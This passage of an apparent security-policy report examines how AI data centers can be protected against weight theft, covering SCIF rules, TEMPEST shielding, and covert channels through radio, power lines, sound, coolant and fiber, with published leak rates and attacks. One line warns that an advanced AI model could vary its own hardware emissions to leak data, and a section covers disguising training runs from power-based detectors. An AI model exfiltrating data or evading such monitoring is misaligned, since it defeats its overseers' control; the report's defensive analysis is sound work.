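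An independent engineer can nevertheless check much of a SCIF without access to secrets, by measuring the sound insulation, setting off the alarms and timing the guards' response. Hiring one would fix much of the self-certification problem and cost little compared with the building. A private assessor would find it harder to decide which threats a particular site faces, and government accreditation would help most with that.

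### AI705 and the Oak Ridge building

Thiergart and colleagues expect that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705, with additional rules for AI data centers and their attached secure offices. The task force is working on such rules under the name AI705. The July 2026 workshop agenda from NIST (2026) describes AI705 as an overlay on ICD 705 for secure work areas and protection against emissions, and lists a talk on it by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the SL5 draft.

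As of early December 2026, the task force does not appear to have published the text of AI705, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it deals with problems such as freight entrances, cameras and guard response times. There is a gap for it to fill, since the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing data center standards rarely require enough control of emissions outside classified settings. The paper recommended starting from a proven baseline, as an overlay on ICD 705 would.

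A government plan is the best evidence that SCIF rules can work at data center size. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Government Computing Facility* describes a classified computing building of about 329,000 square feet in Tennessee, which the laboratory intends to build to full ICD 705 standards. It would have two data halls on the second level, mechanical and electrical equipment below them, and an adjacent three-story support area for staff.

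The building would provide 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. That is at least 35 times the reported capacity of the task force's mock site, and enough for roughly 47,000 to 67,000 H100 accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each. A gigawatt site would have at least ten times that capacity. An AI lab would want to know whether the first-level equipment is inside the SCIF boundary, because that affects how many repair workers need clearances.

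The plan shows that experienced government builders consider a SCIF of this size feasible. It can't yet show what the rules cost in a working data center or whether they would stop an SL5 attacker. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is also designing the building for classified work from the start, so the project can have official accreditation and cleared staff. A private lab would have to find substitutes for both.

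### Drones and neighbors

SCIF rules offer little protection against attacks like the March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's data centers. DoD's requirements for a SCIF perimeter cover forced and covert entry, signs of tampering, observation, sound and, where necessary, electronic emissions. Separate military building standards cover protection against terrorist attacks and weapons fire.

A stronger roof would protect the racks more than it would protect the chillers, transformers and generators, which often stand outside. Spare equipment helps only if the same strike can't destroy it. DoD's example of redundancy is one more chiller or generator than a site needs, which covers a breakdown but not an explosion in the yard where they all stand. A second site far away would do more to keep a lab running, but it would need its own copy of the weights, giving spies another place to steal them. Shooting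 down drones is largely a job for governments.

ICD 705 is stricter abroad. In countries with the highest technical threat, agencies are supposed to avoid leaving secret material in the open. If they can't, they have to keep the material in a vault, with guards no more than five minutes away and cleared Americans present at all times. An AI hall that followed these rules would have to be a vault itself.

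Other tenants in a data center's building are already inside the fence and gate. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center considers it critical to identify who occupies the same building and neighboring buildings. This matters at shared AI sites such as Colossus 2. A foreign intelligence service could recruit an employee of the least careful tenant, even if every tenant is honest, or it could rent space under another company's name.

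ICD 705 has some rules for neighboring spaces that would help. Walls shared with less protected areas need intrusion detection, and pipes and cables that serve a neighbor normally can't run through the SCIF. Where two SCIFs adjoin, any connecting door that isn't a fire exit needs bolts and alarms on both sides. Rival labs could secure a connecting door the same way, so neither would have to trust the other to keep it shut.

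Renting also makes a lab dependent on its landlord. A landlord's access controls can count as an outer layer of a SCIF only under a formal agreement, and an SL5 tenant would want that agreement to include inspections and a say in who guards the site. Shared cooling is harder to address by contract, because if two labs use the same chilled water, someone who can't enter one lab's hall may be able to shut it down from the other's.

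## Radio emissions and shielding

A changing electric current gives off electromagnetic waves, and a computer switches currents on and off billions of times a second. Its wires and circuit boards act as small antennas. The waves carry information because the currents depend on what the machine is doing. A chip draws more power for some calculations than for others, and busy memory radiates differently from idle memory.

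The US government calls the study and control of these leaks TEMPEST. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories noticed that each time an encryption machine advanced a step, an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab jumped. Working from a building across the street, they later recovered about three-quarters of the text such machines were encrypting. By October 1964, the National Security Agency (NSA) had a specification for shielded rooms, which it eventually replaced with *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106. Most people outside government learned of the problem in 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that cheap equipment could reproduce the picture on a computer screen from a distance.

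Van Eck eavesdropped on unintended emissions, but later researchers wrote software that transmits on purpose. *xLED* (2017) traces this work from Kuhn and Anderson's "soft-tempest", which hid data in the emissions of a video cable, to GSMem, a 2015 program that made a PC's memory transmit at cellphone frequencies. A side channel deliberately used to send data out is called a covert channel. These attacks need hostile software inside the building. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced AI model could fill that role by varying its own hardware's emissions.

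### How fast computers can leak

In *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos used a program that needed no administrator rights to make the memory of an ordinary Dell desktop transmit 300,000 bits per second, with less than 1 percent of the bits wrong. The antenna was close to the machine, in the best position they could find. Through a concrete wall 15 cm thick, the rate was 100,000 bits per second, with errors below 0.5 percent. Metal computer cases limited the usable range to about 3 meters, but replacing the metal panel with glass extended it beyond 8 meters.

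Data rates fall with distance. *RAMBO* (2024), which also used computer memory, sent one bit per millisecond up to 3 meters and one bit every ten milliseconds up to 7 meters.

Magnetic channels are much slower, but they can pass through metal. In *ODINI* (2018), Guri and colleagues used the magnetic field of a computer's processor to get data out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. They tested the channel at 1, 10 and 40 bits per second. Zhan and colleagues' comparison of covert channels lists it at 40, but a 2026 comparison lists it at 10, so 40 is best read as the highest speed tested, not a reliable rate through a cage.

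No one could steal a frontier model quickly through any of these channels. Three terabytes of weights are 24 trillion bits, which would take two and a half years to send at BitJabber's top speed and 19,000 years at 40 bits per second. But a 256-bit encryption key would take less than seven seconds even at 40 bits per second, and a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key. A kilobyte of notes on a new training method would take a little over three minutes at the same rate.

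### Emissions from AI chips

*Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) describes a program that made three consumer graphics cards leak more than 130 bits per second through the magnetic field around their power wires. The sensor cost about $3 and sat 10 cm from the computer. With the computer inside a Faraday cage and the sensor in a nearby drawer, the channel still carried 72 bits per second with 0.9 percent errors, or 41 bits per second with almost no errors after error correction. The program also altered radio emissions from the cards' memory, which an antenna picked up 14 meters away when the computer had no shielding.

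Some attacks need no planted software. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, worked out the architecture of neural networks from GPU emissions, even through walls. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) gives the range as up to six meters, and Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* gives the accuracy as up to 97.6 percent. The architecture is less valuable than the weights, and RAND already considered it hard to keep secret.

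Reading the weights themselves seems to require getting much closer. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called BarraCUDA that recovered weights of an image-processing network from the emissions of Nvidia GPUs. *Kraken* (2026) reports extracting weights from Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU specialized for matrix arithmetic, with a probe right next to the chip. For a language model at a distance of 1 meter, through glass, the paper gives only an exploratory analysis of what leaks.

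Small devices are also vulnerable. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering output and information about users' prompts from a 1-billion-parameter language model running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer. Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything* covers a team that extracted a model's design settings from a Google AI chip. It quotes security researcher Mehmet Sencan, who said that anyone running models on a server without physical security has to assume that the models' architecture can leak.

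None of these experiments involved a rack of data center accelerators, and somebody needs to measure one, because it isn't obvious whether a rack would be easier or harder to read. A rack may process many requests at once on dozens of chips, whose signals would overlap, but it also draws far more current. Xiao and colleagues calculated that consumer cards draw up to about 38 amperes, while a 120-kilowatt rack supplied at 48 volts draws 2,500. Running the outgoing and returning currents side by side can cancel much of the resulting magnetic field.

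### How metal weakens a signal

Engineers measure attenuation, the weakening of a signal by a barrier, in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB divides the signal's power by ten, so 100 dB reduces the power to one ten-billionth and the strength of the electric or magnetic field to one hundred-thousandth. Moving a receiver from 1 meter to 100 kilometers from the source in open air would have about the same effect.

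Metal reflects most of a radio wave. The rest enters the metal, drives currents there and fades as it turns into heat. The distance over which the field falls to about 37 percent of its strength is called the skin depth, δ:

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the wave's frequency and μ is the metal's magnetic permeability, which describes how strongly the metal responds to a magnetic field. Each skin depth of metal absorbs 8.7 dB.

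A steel sheet 1 mm thick would absorb about 1,200 dB at 800 MHz, the memory clock frequency of one of Zhan and colleagues' computers. The skin depth at that frequency is about 7 micrometers, so the sheet is 140 skin depths thick. This assumes a resistivity of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ ohm-meters and, pessimistically, a permeability no higher than that of air, 1.26 × 10⁻⁶ henries per meter. No instrument could detect the remaining signal, so in practice any signal outside the box got there through a gap.

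Low-frequency magnetic fields penetrate much further. At 1 kHz, steel's magnetic response helps. If its permeability is 200 times that of air, the skin depth is 0.45 mm and the same sheet absorbs 19 dB. At 5 Hz, the skin depth is more than 6 mm and the sheet absorbs only 1.4 dB. Reflection adds little when a magnetic source is close to the wall. This is why ODINI, whose signals Xiao and colleagues put at a few hertz, could get through a cage.

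Slow signals can't carry much data, however, and magnetic fields fade quickly with distance. In Xiao and colleagues' work, the error rate had already risen to 5.5 percent at 35 cm. Keeping unvetted people and devices a few meters from the racks may protect against magnetic leaks better than thicker steel, although the larger currents in a data center could extend the range.

### Seams, doors, vents and cables

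The longer a thin slot in a shield is, the more it leaks. A common rule of thumb gives its attenuation in decibels as 20 log₁₀(λ / 2L), where λ is the wavelength and L is the length of the slot. At 10 GHz the wavelength is 3 cm, so a slot 1 mm long provides about 24 dB. A gap that size in a door seal undermines the shielding even if the steel around it could absorb hundreds of decibels. Builders therefore weld or tightly clamp the seams and line door frames with springy metal contacts.

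In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* compares measurements from two facilities. One followed NSA 94-106. The other had a standard ICD 705 wall with a layer of shielding, plus radio-shielded doors, filters and treated ducts. The NSA-style facility blocked at least 55 dB more on average, and up to 80 dB more. The magazine attributes the other facility's weaker results partly to its windows and to the usual SCIF shielding foil, which blocks less above about 1.5 GHz. Its owner had also asked for only 10 to 30 dB of shielding.

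Ordinary construction work can weaken a shield further. Builders screw the finishing plasterboard to an ICD 705 wall straight through the shielding. Engineers took these measurements before that step, so the second building's shielding would probably have got worse afterwards. Contractors also hang pipes and ducts from the ceiling on threaded rods, which can make hundreds or thousands of holes. According to In Compliance Magazine, no door on the market meets both the usual SCIF sound requirements and the NSA's radio requirements, and modifying a high-security lock to fit a radio-shielded door voids the lock's security rating. Builders usually install two doors instead, one behind the other.

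The SL5 draft requires radio shielding in Red Zones but sets no attenuation figure for the room. A lab could build an acceptable SCIF wall and get much less radio protection than it expected.

Vents need a different solution, because air has to pass through them. A narrow metal tube blocks radio waves below a certain frequency, called its cutoff, while letting air through. A honeycomb vent contains thousands of these tubes. For roughly square cells 5 mm wide, the cutoff is the speed of light divided by twice the width, or 30 GHz. Well below cutoff, a wave loses 27.3 dB for every cell width it travels. At 10 GHz, a third of the cutoff, the loss is slightly lower, at 25.7 dB per 5 mm, so the honeycomb must be a little under 2 cm deep to reach 100 dB.

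Wider cells let air through more easily but must be much deeper. A 10 mm cell would have to be about 5 cm deep, and a 15 mm cell has its cutoff at exactly 10 GHz, so making it deeper would hardly help.

A copper cable running through the shield defeats the shielding, because it picks up signals inside and radiates them outside. Every metal line therefore needs a filter, including those for thermometers and door switches. Optical fiber is much easier to bring through the shield because it contains no metal, unless the manufacturer adds some for strength, and it can pass through an inexpensive metal tube.

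### What "100 dB" requires

Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks for systems in Weight Enclaves that process covered models. They specify 100 dB of shielding from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, citing NSA 94-106, but allow an equivalent. At low frequencies, this is stricter than the NSA specification for the enclosure itself. The NSA requires a flat 100 dB over that range for the filters on power lines. Krieger Specialty Products' *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), a door manufacturer's guide, lists the enclosure figures and those of an older NSA specification for foil-lined rooms.

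| Type of field | Frequency | NSA 94-106 | NSA 73-2A (foil rooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1 kHz | 20 dB | 10 dB |
| Magnetic | 10 kHz | 56 dB | 20 dB |
| Magnetic | 100 kHz | 90 dB | 30 dB |
| Magnetic | 1 MHz | 100 dB | 40 dB |
| Electric | 1 kHz | 70 dB | Not specified |
| Electric | 10 kHz to 10 MHz | 100 dB | 50 dB |
| Radio waves | 100 MHz to 1 GHz | 100 dB | 50 dB |
| Radio waves | 10 GHz | 100 dB | Not specified |

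The difference matters to anyone buying a rack. Under the NSA's figures, a compliant rack may let through a tenth of a 1 kHz magnetic field, so it might not stop transmissions like those from Xiao and colleagues' graphics cards, which were at around that frequency. On the assumptions above, absorbing 100 dB at 1 kHz would take about 5 mm of steel, or nearly 400 kg for a typical rack, and the doors would still be a problem. Thiergart and colleagues should say which version they mean.

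The 10 GHz upper limit in NSA 94-106 also looks dated. It was ample in 1994, but some copper links inside current AI racks carry 200 gigabits per second on each pair of wires, with signals reaching about 50 GHz. The 5 mm honeycomb stops blocking signals at 30 GHz. Such high frequencies fade quickly in cables and walls, so they may matter less in practice, but testing a rack only up to 10 GHz would not show whether they do.

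To test an enclosure, engineers put a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other, preferably with the transmitter inside. For magnetic and electric fields, the distance between the antennas is 61 cm plus the thickness of the wall. The NSA requires tests around door frames, ducts, filters and accessible joints, and at least one test for every 180 square feet of surface. The worst reading counts as the attenuation of the whole enclosure. Krieger Specialty Products advises testing before installing the interior finishes, while leaks are still easy to reach.

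These methods work better for rooms than for racks. A typical rack is about 60 cm wide and full of servers, which leaves little space for an antenna. IEEE 299, the main civilian test method, applies to enclosures at least 2 meters across, though its companion, IEEE 299.1, covers smaller ones.

Shields also wear out. Krieger Specialty Products says that initial attenuation is above 50 dB for foil rooms, 100 dB for modular rooms and 120 dB for welded ones, but that all of them degrade. Door contacts bend or collect dirt, joints corrode, and people drill holes for new cables. The NSA requires an enclosure to keep its rated attenuation for five years with routine maintenance. Unified Facilities Guide Specifications' *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), which the US military uses in its building contracts, includes tests of whether the doors sag under their own weight and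 whether they still close properly.

### Building, room or rack

*MIL-HDBK-232A*, a US military handbook, lists several places to put the shield: around a single piece of equipment, a rack, a room, or the whole facility. A shield around the building protects everything inside, including offices and cables between halls, but every loading dock, pipe and fire exit creates an opening that has to be protected. A shielded room has fewer openings, and the rest of the building can use ordinary construction.

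Neither protects against a receiver that is already inside. A technician could leave a receiver in the hall, or an attacker could use a less protected computer nearby as one. Shielded racks address both threats. They also make it harder for a machine in a Weight Enclave to signal to a less restricted machine a few meters away. Such signals would bypass the network isolation between the two machines. Thiergart and colleagues want shielded racks as a second layer behind the facility's own shielding.

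Shielding each rack instead of the whole room saves little or no metal. For a hall with 1,000 racks, 3 square meters of floor per rack and a 5-meter ceiling, shielding the walls, floor and ceiling would take about 7,100 square meters of metal, while shielding the racks would take about 9,400. The bigger difference is in the number of doors. The room needs a handful, while the racks need 2,000, one at the front and one at the back of each, and every door needs a working seal.

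Those rack doors would seldom be opened. If a cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 in each rack and one failure an hour, technicians would open a given rack about once every two months, or some 30 times in five years. A busy room door might be opened that many times in a morning. But opening a rack to replace one server removes the shield from the other servers in it. The lab would have to either stop them all during the repair, which loses more computing time, or rely on the room's shield.

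For a new building, it seems better to put a strong shield around the room and weaker ones around the racks. Inspectors can test a room's shield properly, and the rack shields then only have to protect against receivers inside the room. However, two 50 dB layers don't always provide 100 dB of shielding, because a badly filtered cable can carry a signal through both.

### Air, power and liquid cooling

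The main practical problem with shielding a rack is keeping it cool. Cooling a 40-kilowatt rack with air that warms by 15°C takes about 2.2 cubic meters of air per second. A honeycomb panel covering the whole front of the rack could probably let that much through with stronger fans. A 120-kilowatt rack would need three times as much air, which would have to pass through the panel at about 20 kilometers an hour. Dust can also clog the honeycomb and cause the machines behind it to overheat.

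Power and data lines require more openings in the shield. Every power conductor needs a filter large enough for its current, and filters for a dense rack take up space and give off heat. The links between accelerators inside a rack can stay copper, but any data link leaving a shielded rack should be fiber, including those for the management network and sensors, which often use copper because it is cheap. Shielding a group of racks together would keep the short copper links between them inside the shield.

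Liquid cooling makes shielding much easier. If water removes 85 percent of the heat from a 120-kilowatt rack, the remaining 18 kilowatts need only about 1 cubic meter of air per second. A heat exchanger inside the rack could transfer that heat to the water too, so the rack would need no vents. AI data centers are moving to liquid cooling anyway, because air can't remove enough heat from the densest racks.

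The pipes can still leak radio waves. Radio waves travel about nine times more slowly in water than in air, which lowers a pipe's cutoff frequency by the same factor. A metal pipe 25 mm across blocks waves below about 7 GHz when full of air, but only below about 0.8 GHz when full of water. Water absorbs the highest frequencies well, so the weak point is around 1 GHz, close to where computer memory radiates. Splitting the flow among several narrower pipes would raise the cutoff frequency.

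### Shielding or monitoring the airwaves

In its webinar *AI Data Centers & The New Security Landscape*, Bastille argues against shielding data centers with Faraday cages, which it says cost too much and fail over time because seals degrade and utilities need openings. It recommends monitoring for unauthorized radio signals instead, and says Oracle is deploying Bastille's sensors across its AI cloud infrastructure. Bastille sells this monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

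Bastille's practical complaints about shielding are fair, since shields do wear out and every pipe or cable is a possible leak, but they apply best to wrapping an existing building in foil. Companies already build rooms to NSA 94-106, and a purpose-built hall can have shielding in its structure from the start. Bastille's webinar page gives no cost comparison. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the materials for simple metal enclosures, sensors and jamming would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computers. The design exists only on paper, is based on three weeks of research, and accepts leaks of a few thousand bits per second, enough to send an encryption key in a fraction of a second.

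Monitoring can't replace a shield, because it detects transmitters, and an eavesdropper recording a GPU's natural emissions from outside the wall may give off no noticeable signal. Monitoring works better against covert channels. Zhan and colleagues say that receivers tuned near the memory clock's frequency could detect BitJabber, whose signal shows up clearly in the spectrum. But at 100,000 bits per second, BitJabber could leak a 256-bit key in under 3 milliseconds, so the alarm would come too late. Leaking a whole model's weights at that rate would take years, which would give guards time to respond.

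Shielding does not fully contain a powerful transmitter hidden in the hardware. If a device transmitted 1 watt at 800 MHz inside a shield that achieved its full 100 dB of attenuation, a simple antenna ten meters away in open air would still receive about a femtowatt, several times the power of the GPS signals that phones use. A monitor inside the shield would detect such a device immediately, especially in a Red Zone, where the rules ban wireless equipment.

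Shielding and radio monitoring also make each other more effective. A shield keeps out broadcasts and phone signals, so unexpected transmissions inside are easier to spot. Monitors can also reveal when the shield is failing. Engineers could put a weak test transmitter inside, exempt it from the wireless ban, and listen for it outside. They would then detect a worn seal within hours instead of at the next inspection. Ordinary radio monitors would still miss slow magnetic signals, which need separate sensors.

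Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one. The choice depends on how close an attacker can get and how strongly a working AI rack radiates, which a lab can measure before it orders thousands of racks. As a rough guide, the antenna that picked up a graphics card from 14 meters away would have to be within about 4 cm to receive an equally strong signal through a 50 dB shield. An SL5 attacker would have better antennas and could record for months, so 50 dB might not be enough, but every extra decibel makes the doors and vents harder to build.

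## Leaks through power lines, cooling water, sound and fiber

Even a well-shielded room needs power cables, coolant pipes and optical fibers, and each of them can carry a signal out. Signals on cables can be a bigger problem than radio waves, which weaken as they spread. According to Power Systems Design's *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*, a signal that gets onto a wire can travel far beyond the building. A spy could then record it without coming near the guards.

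As with radio, some leaks come from a computer's normal operation and others from a program that sends data on purpose. Hidden hardware can send data much faster than a program. Attackers might install it before the equipment reaches the site. IAPS warns of tampering with cables, cooling and power systems.

### How much a noisy channel can carry

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data reliably:

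C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is that rate in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width of the range of frequencies the signal can use, in hertz. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal at the receiver divided by the power of the noise there. A defender can lower C by filtering out frequencies, weakening the signal or adding noise.

A signal weaker than the noise can still carry data. MIRI calculates how weak a signal must be to carry at most 1 kilobit per second over a 1 GHz band. Capacity divided by bandwidth is then one millionth, so the signal-to-noise ratio can be at most 2^0.000001 − 1, or about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷. The noise must therefore be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal, a difference of about 62 dB.

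Using a narrower band doesn't help the sender if the noise covers the original band evenly. Moving to a 1 MHz band at the same transmitter power would raise the SNR a thousandfold but cut the bandwidth by the same factor, so the limit would still be about 1 kilobit per second. The sender could do much better if the noise had a gap to transmit in.

### Power cables

Some of the variation in a processor's power draw passes through the power supply onto the cable. For *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) wrote a program that sent data by varying a computer's workload, and they read the data with a sensor clamped around the computer's power cable. A desktop sent 1,000 bits per second without errors. A server sent 100 without errors, or 200 with about 1 percent of the bits wrong.

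At the building's electrical panel, where other equipment added noise, the desktop sent only 10 bits per second, with an error rate of 4.2 percent. That is still fast enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in 26 seconds. Distance gives little protection, because indoor wiring weakens these signals by only about 10 dB per kilometer.

Guri and colleagues tested one computer at a time. In a data hall, thousands of other machines would probably mask the signal from a single server, but hostile code that changed the load on many servers simultaneously would produce a much stronger signal.

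Ordinary AI work also leaks information through power use. *Energon* (2025) reports that the power draw of data center GPUs varies with the size of the language model they run, which can help identify the model. Evidence for more serious leaks comes mostly from other hardware. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) found that most power attacks on AI models targeted ordinary processors, reconfigurable chips and small embedded devices, and that few researchers had studied training.

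Training could also show up in a whole site's power draw, because about once a second the chips compute together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a site and found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the work done per step evaded the detector. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of runs. In small-scale training tests, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing.

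A saboteur could learn from swings in a site's power draw when a training run was under way, but a spy couldn't steal weights this way. Power-line filters can't remove the swings, because they are slower than the 60 Hz supply that the filters have to let through. Batteries or capacitors could smooth them out. If a 100-megawatt site dropped to 70 megawatts for 0.3 seconds of every second, they would need to store only about 2 kilowatt-hours, but absorb 21 megawatts during each dip. Grid operators already want data centers to control these swings, so the same equipment may serve both purposes.

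Power-line filters work better against higher-frequency signals, but ordinary ones are not enough. US limits on electrical interference in power lines start at 150 kHz or higher, while the PowerHammer attack worked below 24 kHz. TEMPEST filters block more, but MIRI says they typically still pass a range of several kilohertz, because a filter that cuts off too close to 60 Hz wastes power.

MIRI calculates that each power cable could leak 10 kilobits per second, given a 10 kHz range and a signal as strong as the noise. An eight-rack Nvidia unit has 64 power cables, so it could leak 640 kilobits per second in total, or 4.3 megabits per second if the signal were 100 times as strong as the noise. A filter that met the NSA's requirement of 100 dB from 1 kHz upward would leave a tenth of the bandwidth, which would still allow a total of 64 kilobits per second with signal and noise equal.

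MIRI therefore suggests adding noise to the cables, which it expects would limit leakage through each one to tens of bits per second. The noise source's location matters, because, as Guri and colleagues point out, a jammer at the electrical panel does not protect against a sensor clamped to the cable between the computer and the panel. The location of filters matters too. A signal can radiate from the unfiltered wire to the filtered one, so filters belong at the wall of the shielded area, with metal separating the two sides.

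Thiergart and colleagues require "dedicated power conditioning" in Red Zones to prevent analysis of the power line, but they don't say how much it has to block.

### Sound and vibration

Coils and capacitors vibrate as the current through them changes, and fans speed up when chips get hot. In 2013, researchers recovered encryption keys from the sounds that processors caused while using the keys. *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020) describes a program that used a computer's power supply as a loudspeaker without needing administrator rights.

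Purpose-built ultrasonic devices are much faster. MIRI's survey collects these laboratory measurements:

| Path | Rate |
|---|---|
| 6 m of air | 180 kilobits per second |
| 0.7 m of air | 800 kilobits per second |
| 50 mm of aluminum | 2 megabits per second |
| 63.5 mm of steel | 17.37 megabits per second |
| Two 5 mm steel plates with 100 mm of fluid between them | 19.2 kilobits per second |

The experiments that sent signals through metal used clean, flat surfaces and a gel to improve contact, so a device hidden in a rack would probably do worse.

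Sound passes poorly from air into metal and back out. MIRI estimates a loss of about 88 dB for ultrasound through one metal panel, and 15 to 25 dB for each right-angle bend in an opening. A metal enclosure built to block radio therefore also blocks most airborne sound, and its vents are the weak point. The sound ratings in the SL5 draft are less useful here because they concern audible speech.

A defender can also mask sound with noise. *POWER-SUPPLaY* lists the disturbance to people as a drawback, but this matters much less in a data hall full of fans than in a quiet office.

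Vibration travels best through continuous, uniform material, so the defense is to break up its path. MIRI recommends leaving air between racks and putting vibration-absorbing mounts under them. Any rigid pipe, cable tray or earthquake brace joining two racks would carry vibration across the gap, so these connections would need flexible sections.

### Cooling water

Coolant can carry sound and electrical signals from rack to rack. Water-filled pipes guide sound well, but MIRI found few strong experiments on this. In the closest one, researchers sent data at 4 megabits per second through layers of steel and water, not along a pipe.

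Treated cooling water also conducts electricity slightly. In MIRI's example, a column of water 2 meters long and 1 square centimeter across has a resistance of about 20 million ohms. A 10-millivolt signal would be about 34 dB above the water's thermal noise. MIRI gives a capacity of 1.5 megabits per second over a 100 kHz band, but its figures work out to 1.1. It describes this as an order-of-magnitude estimate that nobody has independently verified, and treats hundreds of kilobits per second as the conservative figure. Pumps and power equipment would add more noise, so the real rate could be much lower.

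Connecting the cooling pipes and the water to the grounded metal enclosure would drain away most of any electrical signal they carry. It wouldn't stop sound, so MIRI proposes interrupting the water column with an air gap, where the coolant falls into a tank inside the enclosure. The gap would also expose any cable hidden in the pipe, and a transparent tank would let inspectors see the cable.

Letting cooling water fall through an air gap can interrupt the electrical path, but only if the water breaks into drops, because an unbroken stream would still conduct. If the water carried 85 percent of the heat from eight 120-kilowatt racks and warmed by 10°C, about 20 liters would have to fall every second. The water would then need another pump to restore its pressure, and contact with air would add oxygen and dust, which can corrode or clog the narrow channels that cool the chips.

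A sealed heat exchanger, in which heat passes between two separate water loops through metal plates, would avoid these problems. Grounding the plates would block most electrical signals, but sound could still cross them. A lab could measure how much gets through before deciding whether it needs the waterfall. The SL5 draft's facility rules do not mention coolant as a path for signals.

### Extra light in optical fiber

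Optical fiber doesn't carry electrical signals, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) says it offers the highest protection from electromagnetic leaks. But tampered equipment could still send hidden data through the fiber by adding a color of light that the monitors don't look for, or by making tiny changes to the timing or polarization of the normal pulses.

MIRI gives no measured rate for such a channel. In principle, an extra color of light could carry as much data as a normal one, which is hundreds of gigabits per second in current equipment. At that speed, a frontier model's weights could leak in minutes, so fiber is the most dangerous of these routes for the weights.

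A fiber can also act as a microphone. Distributed acoustic sensing instruments send light down a fiber and use the light that returns to detect vibrations along kilometers of it. A commercial instrument can pick up vibrations of up to 50 kHz. At the 25 dB signal-to-noise ratio that MIRI infers from one experiment, the Shannon–Hartley limit would be about 415 kilobits per second. MIRI expects megabits per second to be possible with better hardware. A vibrating device in a rack could therefore send data to a fiber that isn't connected to a computer.

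The defense is to convert the light to electricity and back at the edge of the protected area. A receiver turns the incoming pulses into bits, and a separate laser that the defender controls sends those bits on as new light. None of the original light gets out, so extra colors and odd polarization disappear. An outsider also can't use the fiber behind the converter as a microphone. Inspectors still have to look for spare fibers, which are thin enough to hide inside almost any solid object.

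Conversion doesn't remove information hidden in the bits. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends active devices that also even out the timing of messages and rewrite their headers, which hold addressing information. These devices suit links between a data center and the outside world better than links between accelerators, which carry far more data and tolerate less delay.

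MIRI estimates that a handful of optical transceivers, at hundreds of dollars each, would be enough for a unit that only runs models. A unit used for training needs hundreds of fast ones, which together cost several percent of the servers' price.

### MIRI's retrofit design

In May 2026, MIRI's technical governance team published a design for existing data centers that combines many of these defenses. A box of thin sheet metal surrounds each group of eight racks, with more metal between the racks. Air, water and cables enter through passages with at least two right-angle bends. The boxes would be much cheaper than NSA-grade shielding but would leak more.

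Jammers inside the box partly make up for this by filling the radio frequencies with noise. Only the defender knows the exact pattern of the noise, so the defender's receivers can subtract it and detect any signal underneath. MIRI cites a test in which ordinary radios removed 39 dB of known noise this way. The defender can also briefly switch off the jammers without warning and listen for transmissions. To leak data undetected, a hidden transmitter would need a signal strong enough for its owner to pick up through the noise but too weak for the defender to detect once the noise is gone.

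Inspectors make surprise visits to look for antennas, ultrasonic devices and hidden fiber, and they sometimes take equipment apart. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if somebody tunneled under the building and drilled upward.

MIRI's calculation can overstate the protection against outgoing signals because it adds the benefits of shielding and noise together. That is right for a signal coming in from outside, because the box weakens the signal but not the noise inside. For a signal going out, the box weakens both. Unless the shielding pushes the signal far below the outside receiver's own background noise, the jammers have to provide the whole 62 dB. Drowning out a hidden 1-milliwatt transmitter across a 1 GHz band would then take about 1.4 kilowatts of noise, more than a typical microwave oven produces. The sensors would probably catch a 1-milliwatt transmitter, so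 the design depends more on them, and less on the cheap metal shielding, than the calculation implies.

MIRI estimates that, with mass production, the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each eight-rack unit, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks at $4 million each. The steel for the box costs only a few hundred dollars. Power filters probably cost the most, but MIRI couldn't determine their price precisely because manufacturers mostly build them by hand to order.

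The total leaves out guards, inspections, installation and lost computing time. It also can't include the optical converters for training, which would cost more than the whole estimate. Inspections could cost more still. Destroying ten racks to search them would cost $40 million, as much as the parts for at least 260 units.

### Whether it would stop a thief

MIRI designed the data center to check compliance with an international agreement on AI. The suspect is the data center's owner, so inspectors from the other side install the defenses. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes the assumption that an owner who wants to cheat in secret will hold back if the penalty times the chance of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If cheating were worth $1 billion and inspectors caught one attempt in ten, a penalty above $10 billion would be enough.

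A country might lose that much by breaking a treaty, but a foreign intelligence service that steals a model can deny it. If the service faces almost no consequences when caught, even a 90 percent chance of detection won't deter it. Detecting the theft afterward also doesn't make the stolen information secret again.

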